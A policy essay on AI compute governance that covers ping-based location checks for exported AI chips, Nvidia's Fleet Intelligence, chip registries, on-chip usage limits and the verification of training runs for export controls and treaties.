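Suppose the server is in Singapore and the export licence forbids China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so one 10-millisecond reply rules it out. A cautious regulator might assume that the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres but still excludes Hainan. The test gets harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to reply within about 1.3 milliseconds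 to show that it was not in China.

The reply time to one server places the chip within a circle around that server, and the circle often covers several countries. Chips in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta could both answer the Singapore server within 10 milliseconds, though a licence might allow chips in only one of those cities. If a server in Jakarta then gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of Jakarta and can't be in Malaysia. Each extra server adds a circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Extra servers also limit the damage from a fault or break-in at any one of them.

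These limits are loose in practice because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs a moment to sign its reply. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 10 milliseconds to answer, which would show only that it was within 1,000 kilometres. These delays all make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might mean that the chip is in China or that the network was busy. The regulator can tighten the limit by sending many pings and using the fastest reply.

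Regulators can also estimate a chip's location by comparing its delays with those of machines in known places. Academic tests of such methods have reached a median error below 100 kilometres. That is accurate enough to identify the country in most of the world, though half the estimates would have larger errors than that.

Satellite positioning is more precise than timing a chip's replies, but AI Frontiers notes that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls and that an attacker can fake them. The timing method comes largely from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They thought regulators could use the results to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. In Ansari's account of the paper, the system would need several dozen servers around the world, and the H100 already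 had a secure area that could sign the replies.

The scheme depends on the private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need it to tell apart millions of nearly identical chips, even after years of heat and wear.

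### What the CSET study found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, compares pings with other ways of finding a chip. Its criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It covers five categories of methods, including geolocation, which has three versions.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
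|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips away for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's hardware | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellites locate the chip | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
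| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the rejected methods fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Poor security is an expected weakness of the methods that rely on the owner, because a smuggler has a reason to film the wrong room or leave a server off the list.

To choose between the two methods that passed, inspections and pings, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result is strong but has two limits. Every scenario used the same model with different inputs, so all of them would be wrong if the model left out something important, such as smugglers learning to fool the pings. The simulations also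 compared the methods only with each other, so they don't show whether either is worth its cost.

CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". That sounds higher than the estimate in IAPS's paper, which is under $1 million to set up and run the system for several years. The two may cover different expenses. Servers are cheap, but somebody must also write and maintain the software on the chips, keep track of where each chip belongs and visit suspicious sites. Even several times the IAPS figure would be small compared with the value of the goods at stake. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* cites a reported order from a customer in China for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip.

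CSET concludes that location verification would generate leads for BIS by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and would make smuggling more expensive because smugglers would have to work around it. Feldgoise said the extra expense could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

CSET describes the results of pings as leads rather than proof, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a country has a million licensed chips and smugglers have diverted 30,000 of them. The pings flag 90 per cent of the diverted chips, but they also flag 2 per cent of the others because of network faults, repairs and slow connections. BIS then receives 27,000 correct flags and 19,400 false ones, so about four in ten flags are wrong. A flag alone would not be enough for a conviction, but flags would tend to cluster by site, so an agency that had no idea where to look would have a list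 of buildings to visit. This is why CSET wants physical inspections to follow up the pings.

The study also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on a report in Tech Times, puts CSET's figure for accuracy at about 20 miles at best. At fibre speed, 20 miles adds only a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay, so reaching that accuracy would take a dense network of servers. Even then, the check couldn't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, for example, is about 16 miles from central Singapore, so a chip could cross that border without the pings detecting the move. This matters little for checking whether a chip is in China, but it matters more if each licence names a building.

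The same article adds that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake an approved location. An ordinary reseller probably could not, so the check is likely to catch small smugglers more often than state-backed operations. Data centres without an outside connection can't answer pings and would need inspections.

Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who has it and what they do with it, and a ping checks only where it is. A sceptical article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers in the region or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but this objection is weaker. A data centre takes days to dismantle,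 so a regulator looking for smuggled chips would need only weekly pings.

Given these limits, CSET recommends that if policymakers want location verification, BIS should at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, so that industry can develop and test solutions. After a testing period, BIS could require whichever method works best or keep the choice open. CSET also recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner, and that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

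### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia's own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is the largest working example of the technology. Nvidia sells it as a way for data-centre operators to look after their chips, and catching smugglers is at most a side benefit. The customer installs a small program on its servers. According to TechSpot, the program collects data such as hardware health and energy use and sends it to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform, where the operator can view all its hardware at once, by site or by server.

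The software does two things that matter for export controls. First, it performs attestation, in which the chip produces cryptographic evidence that it is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. Nvidia checks this evidence against reference values through an online service. Second, the software uses communication delays to estimate which country a chip is in. According to TechInformed, Nvidia demonstrated this feature privately to customers before releasing it.

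On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. This is decent evidence that the software is practical, because customers have installed it and officials no longer need to rely on a laboratory demonstration. The objection that such software would disrupt a commercial data centre too much now looks weak.

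The figure is much weaker evidence about smuggling. The software was opt-in, as Tom's Hardware noted, so the 100,000 chips probably belong to owners with nothing to hide. Nvidia has not published how often the software gets the country wrong, or whether it has ever found a diverted chip. Without such data, nobody can replace the 90 and 2 per cent in the invented example above with real values. According to Voltgrid News, attestation works only on Nvidia's newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although Brass and Aarne thought the older H100 could support a location check too.

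Coverage is also small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If each chip in the programme is worth three H100s, which is generous, the programme's chips add up to 2 per cent of that total. The total includes other companies' chips, so the programme's share of Nvidia's own fleet is higher, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia has decided to make the tool compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips, so coverage should grow.

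Fleet Intelligence departs significantly from CSET's recommendations because Nvidia, rather than a third party, runs the servers and the service that checks the evidence. Nvidia also designs the chips and profits from selling them. It may do all this honestly, but if it discovered that a large customer was reselling its chips to China, it would have to choose between reporting the customer and keeping the revenue. A third-party operator would avoid this conflict of interest.

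### Can the industry do it?

The chip industry has publicly argued that compulsory tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. The association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Foster said that Nvidia representatives had never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up in private, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for confirmation.

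This account of Nvidia's position comes from a politician who wants the bill to pass, recalling a private conversation, and it is unclear what "this" referred to. A public admission by Nvidia would deserve the most weight because it would go against the company's interest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also asserts that Nvidia agrees it can implement software-based location verification, and calls the technology proven. CSET's long discussion of shortcomings suggests that "proven" is too strong.

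Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than either statement. It had location software by December 2025, three months before the industry association called tracking potentially infeasible. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia can build a system that pings chips and roughly locates them when their owners cooperate, but no public test shows that it can catch an owner who is trying to cheat. A company facing penalties for every undetected smuggler would have good reason to call the mandate infeasible, even if its engineers could write the software in a few months. "Untested" was therefore a fairer criticism than "potentially infeasible", though the industry could have answered it at any time by running a test and publishing the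 results.

Technical gaps explain some of the delay, but a decreasing share of it. In 2023 there was no detailed public design. From 2024 there was one, with a low cost estimate, and the leading chip had most of the necessary features. The system still lacked a working network of servers, measured error rates and better protection for the keys. Those gaps were a good reason not to impose one particular technology, and CSET was still advising a testing period in September 2026, but they hardly justified not starting the tests two years earlier. Nobody with the power to order a trial did so, which fits weak demand or slow administration better than a flaw in the idea.

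### What a chip registry would hold

A ping might show that a certain chip is within 300 kilometres of Jakarta. To tell whether that is a problem, the regulator needs to know where the chip is supposed to be and who is supposed to own it. A chip registry would hold this information.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one of the fuller chip registries. Manufacturers would register each high-performance chip when they made it. A central database would record the chip's serial number, location of use, declared purpose, every owner, and every transfer between organisations or across borders. Independent auditors would visit the largest data centres to check the records against the machines.

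In one more modest version, reported by Export Compliance Daily (2025), companies would tell BIS whenever a restricted AI chip changes owner or location and a foreign party or place is involved, and BIS would store the reports. Purely domestic sales would be left out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked BIS for another version, a registry of large collections of advanced chips inside the United States. The proposals differ because a government needs to follow chips abroad to enforce export controls, but also needs to count them at home to know who could train a dangerous model.

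A registry also helps regulators interpret missing location reports. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that if a large number of chips stopped reporting their locations, regulators would know that somebody might be evading the rules. To draw that inference, they need to know how many chips should be reporting and how many have broken or been scrapped. If 5 per cent of a million chips stop reporting each year for ordinary reasons, a smuggler's 5,000 chips could easily go unnoticed among those 50,000. A record of disposals would account for most of the ordinary losses and make the smuggled chips easier to detect.

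### The comparison with nuclear material

Ansari and others compare a chip registry to nuclear material accounting, which inspectors use to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to a weapon. A nuclear plant's operator records the opening stock, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves. Inspectors measure what is there and investigate any difference.

The same sum works for a data centre. If a company starts the year with 20,000 chips, buys 4,000, sells 1,500 and scraps 300, it should have 22,200. An inspector who counts 21,900 asks where the missing 300 went.

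In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They can be counted one by one, whereas a plant that processes plutonium by the tonne always has some measurement error and material stuck in its pipes. Small losses of chips also matter less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but nobody can train a frontier model with eight chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore thinks random audits would probably be enough. A data centre that can train such a model needs so many chips that a sample should turn up evidence of diversion.

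Making untracked chips is difficult too. Sastry and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a secret factory for such "ghost chips" anywhere near the leading edge. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips below 14 nanometres, a rough marker of advanced manufacturing. A registry could therefore start with a nearly complete list.

The comparison with nuclear verification is less encouraging after the chips leave the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. Nuclear inspectors also work under treaties whose members accepted inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and five regional agreements that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones. No treaty gives anyone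 the right to count chips in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, so an American registry would depend on export licence conditions and the goodwill of host governments.

### Old chips, resale, small chips and foreign chips

A new registry would miss the chips already in use. Their makers know who first bought them but often don't know who has them now. A government could order current owners to register, and most large cloud companies would comply, but owners of smuggled chips would not. No new registry or location check would cover the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks are already in China. The gap would shrink over time because AI chips age quickly. Epoch AI found that a single newer model, the B300, already made up most of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia was selling.

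Resale is the weakest point in tracking exported chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via south-east Asia. It also examined the complicated ownership of a large importer. A registry that recorded only the latest buyer's name might show nothing wrong. Belfield would make the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. This gives sellers a strong reason to report each sale, because they remain responsible until they do. The rule works badly if the latest holder is a shell company with no assets, so whoever runs the registry would also need to check who really owns each buyer.

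The rules must also set how powerful a chip has to be before it is tracked. Sastry and colleagues suggested limiting tracking to particular chips or large volumes, partly to protect individuals' privacy. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, which is above the 4,800 level in the 2023 export rules. Three of them roughly match one H100 in raw speed. A threshold low enough to cover such cards would put gamers in a government database, but a higher one would let a buyer collect thousands of them untracked. Exempting small purchases is a reasonable compromise, because gaming cards are much harder to combine into a large training cluster.

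Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers would never appear in an American registry. This doesn't affect enforcement of US export controls, since the United States doesn't control their sale, but it is a serious gap for an international agreement on AI development, which would need China to keep matching records. The gap was fairly small at first: CNAS found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025. It will widen as China makes more of its own chips.

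### Why has no government built one?

The single responsible body in CSET's study would have to keep something very close to a chip registry, though the study does not call it that. To know the intended location of every exported chip after several sales, it must identify each chip, hold an approved address for it and receive notice whenever the chip moves or changes hands. These records would cover most of what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would put in the central database, except for each chip's declared purpose and any chip that never leaves the United States.

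One political difference is that a government would normally keep a registry, whereas CSET would let BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties do so. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that under the bill companies, not the government, would verify where the chips are. If each designer keeps its own list, BIS gets the benefit of a registry without keeping one, but it must trust several private databases and cannot easily track a buyer who uses more than one supplier.

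Technical difficulty does not explain why no government has created even a registry of chips' owners and locations. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated such a registry as highly feasible in under a year. Ansari rates it "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Sastry and colleagues raised the lack of a cheap physical identifier as an open question, but this matters less for recent chips because Nvidia already fuses unique cryptographic keys into the H100 during manufacture. The database would not be large by government standards, since American states keep records on more than 270 million vehicles, including every change of owner.

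Keeping the records accurate is the harder problem. It takes staff to chase foreign companies for missing reports, investigate suspicious buyers and visit data centres, and BIS has few to spare. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources extremely constrained, and CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staffing shortages that could slow even the exports the administration wants. The need for staff is a real drawback of the design, but the shortage is also partly a political choice, because Congress decides how many inspectors BIS can hire. Reports from sellers would also cost the agency much less than finding the same facts itself.

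The most likely reason BIS never drafted a rule for a chip registry, even before 2025, is that few officials had a use for one. Under a total ban on sales to China, BIS could recognise a violation without a list, and before location checks existed there was nothing to compare the list with. The timing weakly favours the design-flaw explanation, but a basic registry was feasible, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration is known to have tried one and found that it failed. If so few officials had a use for a registry, there was hardly any demand to lose in 2025, and demand began to grow only when Congress took up location verification and the Trump administration started licensing faster chips for China.

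## Can a chip limit or prove what it computes?

A chip in an approved data centre can pass every location check and still train a model that its export licence forbids. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit how much the chip computes or find out what it has computed. Metering would count a chip's work and could stop the chip at a limit. Training-run verification would check a developer's claims about how much computing went into a model and how that computing was used. If technical gaps stopped any part of compute governance, they should have stopped these proposals, which were the most ambitious of 2023 and 2024.

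### Thousands of small locks

A regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, because the smuggler can keep it in a shielded building with no internet connection. So the chip has to stop by itself unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of this kind of switch into each chip.

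Each switch is a small circuit called a security block, which stores a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. That authority signs the number with a private key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the chip and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation the block performs then subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working.

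Each block also does a small job for the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, so the chip's results are wrong if some blocks stop. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits those blocks control. The authority sends the chip licences and receives only random numbers, so it learns nothing about the customer's model. The design can therefore limit a chip's use but can't show what the chip was used for.

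The random numbers stop an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block took two licences a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion numbers. If each number is 128 bits long, the chance that a new one matches any of those is about 1 in 10^25.

The blocks need little silicon. Most of each block checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

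Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget for a block that must also resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But if each block were five times as large, the total would still be only 2.5 per cent of the chip, so chip area is a poor reason to reject the design. The engineering work is a better reason, because designers must place the blocks where they don't slow the chip, check that no useful computation can bypass them, and ensure that a fault doesn't lock out honest customers.

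A common attack on security chips is to disturb the voltage, or fire a laser at the circuit, at the exact moment it checks a signature. Petrie's design makes this harder because the attack has to work on thousands of circuits in every chip, rather than once as on an ordinary chip. The design offers less protection if all the circuits share a flaw, or if one voltage disturbance can affect many of them together. Petrie therefore suggests randomising when the circuits make their checks and mixing several circuit designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography.

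The private key is harder to protect by repetition. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate to use it. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which may worry an owner whose centre has no outside connection. Petrie estimates the data at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 128 bits each would produce 160 kilobytes.

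A regulator also learns little about the size of a training run from a limit on each chip. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 2.6 × 10^21 in thirty days, so about 39,000 such chips could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time. But 39,000 unconnected customers who each kept one chip busy would use up the same allowances. To limit training runs, a regulator would also need to know which chips were working together.

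### A second processor in a sealed box

FlexHEG, a secure processor design, could provide that information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two components: a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and a tamper-proof enclosure around both. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the work.

The guarantee processor could take in the chip's instructions, memory contents, traffic with other chips and power use. It would then produce a signed statement, for example that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Guarantee processors could also exchange authenticated messages, so that a cluster could add up its work without counting anything twice. If the authorities also wanted enforcement,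 the processor could block computations that broke a rule.

In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so nobody has to trust the chip's own reports. The processor could check the chip by repeating only part of its work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*), so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's power could double-check one unit at a time.

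Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for a mechanism that limits or proves what an AI chip computes is the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles traffic between servers and can read the chip's memory, and a data-centre operator can replace it with another company's product. Using the card would avoid waiting for a new generation of AI chips, but a part added later is also easier to remove or bypass.

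The enclosure is meant to prevent that. Sensors in its walls would detect an intrusion and wipe the secret keys, so the device could no longer sign statements. The enclosure might also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Industry already makes such enclosures on a small scale. IBM and Private Machines sell security devices with the highest rating under the US federal standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM model.

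An enclosure for AI chips is harder to build because a single H100 can draw 700 watts and coolant has to get in and out. Technicians also need to repair the machines, and a false alarm could destroy expensive equipment. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG to add only 1 or 2 per cent to costs in a typical case, or 5 per cent where regulation requires it, but these figures are rough goals, not measurements.

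Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip's communication. Even a perfect device could not determine a user's purpose, because searching for flaws in a computer system involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security. One prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail. It demonstrates a useful way to collect evidence, but the enclosure and the control over the chip's data are more difficult. Ansari's April 2026 review found that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or Petrie's security blocks, or tested them against physical attack.

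### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest design needs no new chip hardware. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory use, communication and power. The counters are meant to help engineers debug programs, but a regulator could use them to measure how the chip is used.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing in which the firmware counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. Each licence names the chip, gives the number of cycles it may run and carries an identifier that prevents the licence from being reused. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would need a licence for about 147 trillion cycles to run for a day.

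Clock cycles measure time more than work, because a chip can spend many of them waiting for data. Counting arithmetic operations would be better, but owners can reach those counters through the firmware. An attacker can also replace the firmware, then disturb the voltage just as the chip checks the new version's signature at start-up. A chip without protection against this may wrongly accept the new version. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to avoid depending on a single such check.

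Chip companies have sold chips with similar restrictions for their own reasons. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock features on processors they already own. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that more of them would go to gamers. But Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that removed it from others. Both sides can cite this case, because Nvidia built the restriction quickly when it had a commercial motive, and customers with their own commercial motive quickly defeated it.

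Ansari rates existing counters as the weakest of the three designs against a determined attacker. The review suggests using them for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and reserving enclosed processors for international agreements. That is sensible because a large American cloud company would risk much more by tampering with its chips than it could save on licences.

### Re-running a developer's training

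Shavit's method for detecting forbidden training requires the chip's firmware to save snapshots of the model at random moments. Otherwise, the owner could swap in a permitted model just before each snapshot. The firmware also computes a hash of each snapshot, a short code that identifies it, and stores the hash where the owner cannot change it.

The developer must then match each snapshot to a "training transcript", the record of data, settings and intermediate copies of the model that Shavit would require. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only a few randomly chosen stretches. For each stretch, the inspector starts from one intermediate copy, trains on the recorded data and compares the result, W′, with the developer's next copy, W. The stretch passes if the distance between them, ‖W − W′‖, is less than a small tolerance ε. Shavit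 took this check from "proof of learning", a technique for showing who trained a model.

Inspectors would need to check only a few chips to catch a very large training run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly performs 1.27 × 10^26 operations of forbidden training over a year. That would take about 4,000 chips running at full speed, or 4 per cent of the total. Shavit assumes each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so each of those 4,000 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least one snapshot in a thirty-day inspection period. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8 per cent chance of exposing the run. Inspecting five chips a month, or 60 over the year, would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.962⁶⁰).

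Detecting smaller runs takes far more inspections. Catching one the size of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, would require about 13,300 chip inspections a year at the same company. Shavit also estimated that catching any run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take around 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

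### Why the transcripts are hard to trust

The sampling arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a snapshot will expose a forbidden run, which depends on whether the inspector can recognise a false transcript.

Tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic make two training runs of the same program drift apart, so the inspector has to accept an approximate match. A cheat can exploit that tolerance, and researchers have published several ways to make false transcripts pass the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's problem is harder than the one proof of learning addresses, which is stopping an outsider from claiming someone else's model. In Shavit's case, the cheat ran the training, knows exactly what happened and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run.

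Some tricks are fairly simple to prevent. A developer might report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring every run to start from random values that they can reproduce. They can also make the developer record a hash of the training data before starting, when nobody knows which moments the chip will save. But Shavit saw no obvious way to hash the data in advance for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates data by acting and then learns from the results. This gap matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning has become a major part of training frontier models.

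Another problem is that developers won't hand over their data and models, so the inspector has to re-run the training without seeing them. Shavit's solution is a "trusted cluster", a set of machines with no outside connection that both sides believe to be secure. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The United States and China, for example, would have to agree on who made the chips, who installed them and who guarded the building.

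Inspectors also have to deal with undeclared computing. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no simple way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging until someone found one. Owners may also have older or smuggled chips that the inspectors don't know about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this partly as an accounting problem, in which inspectors check the declared work and then whether the remaining computing capacity would be enough for a violation. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If verified jobs account for 6.8 million of them, the other 400,000 could supply at most about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. That is more than twice the amount used to train Chinchilla, but it would take nearly 70 such months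 to reach 10^26. Inspectors could therefore tolerate some unexplained use if the rule covered only the largest models. They would still need other evidence, such as intelligence reports, to rule out a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely separate ways of checking compliance. One uses features inside AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips to intercept network traffic or measure signals such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but concluded that without much more research, states could probably get around the first three. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

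A plausible answer exists, but it is still far from tested. Three years after Shavit described transcript checking as an open problem, Ansari still found no provably secure method and no system that could handle a frontier training run.

### What Ansari's review found

Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms by how close they are to working in practice, using a four-point scale adapted from engineers' nine "technology readiness levels".

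| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registry, location checks by software, cloud customer checks |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, training-run verification, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
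| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

Ansari found that treaties depend most on the less mature mechanisms. This is because rival states, unlike a domestic regulator, cannot demand records from each other's companies and punish those that lie, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on trust.

The finding is broadly right but slightly oversimplified. Ansari lists six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification, and four are in the "requires R&D" group. The other two are physical inspections, which are ready now, and controls on chip factories and their equipment, which are partly in place. A treaty could begin with those two if its members accepted intrusive visits.

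The ratings are also one researcher's reading of published work. Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed and could not see secret projects inside chip companies or governments, so the ratings may understate how advanced the field is. But a company with a working on-chip meter would have had little reason to hide it from the officials who asked for ideas in 2023.

Onni Aarne and colleagues estimate for CNAS that developing the mechanisms alone would take 18 months to four years. In Ansari's account, they would then take another four years to become widespread enough, which brings the total to between five and a half and eight years.

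Petrie and Aarne reached a similar figure using a different method. They allowed one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. Epoch AI's data suggested a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The agreement is only modest support, because Aarne worked on both estimates and Petrie and Aarne describe their design time as rough. Both estimates count from when a chip company begins serious work, so the time remaining doesn't shrink until then.

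Adding equipment to existing chips could be much faster. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. If they are right, the long estimates apply to the most secure designs, and a government could have had a less secure one much sooner.

### Who paid for the engineering?

Under the lost-demand explanation, on-chip metering is immature because nobody paid to develop it. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, manufacturers would probably include licensing in future chips only if a regulation or treaty required it.

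The public record of funding is incomplete, but it doesn't show a fall in development money when American politics changed in 2025. Such a fall would be expected if a loss of demand that year had caused the stall.

Before 2025, the little money aimed directly at these mechanisms came mostly from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* offered an estimated $1 million to $4 million. The fund hoped to raise components from readiness levels of 2 to 4 to levels of 6 or 7, and to have convincing prototypes within twelve months. The roughly $4 million that FlexHEG projects received in November 2024 probably came from this offer. Some grants were tiny, such as the $22,000 one recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*.

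The fund's $4 million was a very small budget for the task. It would buy 80 H100s at $50,000 each, the price in the smuggling case that CNAS cited. Designing a new leading-edge processor costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund's twelve-month target was reasonable for demonstrating a few parts, but nobody could have expected the money to produce a secure AI chip.

In September 2024, White House and Defense Department officials announced funding for related work, including a University of Maryland project to make graphics processors more secure at low cost. The project aimed to protect the hardware from attack, and the announcement did not mention licences or limits on training. ARIA's FlexHEG study in Britain was closer to the original proposals, but it paid for reports, not a chip.

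More funding was available for on-chip mechanisms after the change of government. In the first half of 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for work such as location checks, offline licensing, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Longview was also considering another $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would build working FlexHEG devices within two to three years. Offers and plans are weaker evidence than finished projects, but these were larger than the 2024 round, and we would expect funding to shrink if demand had been lost.

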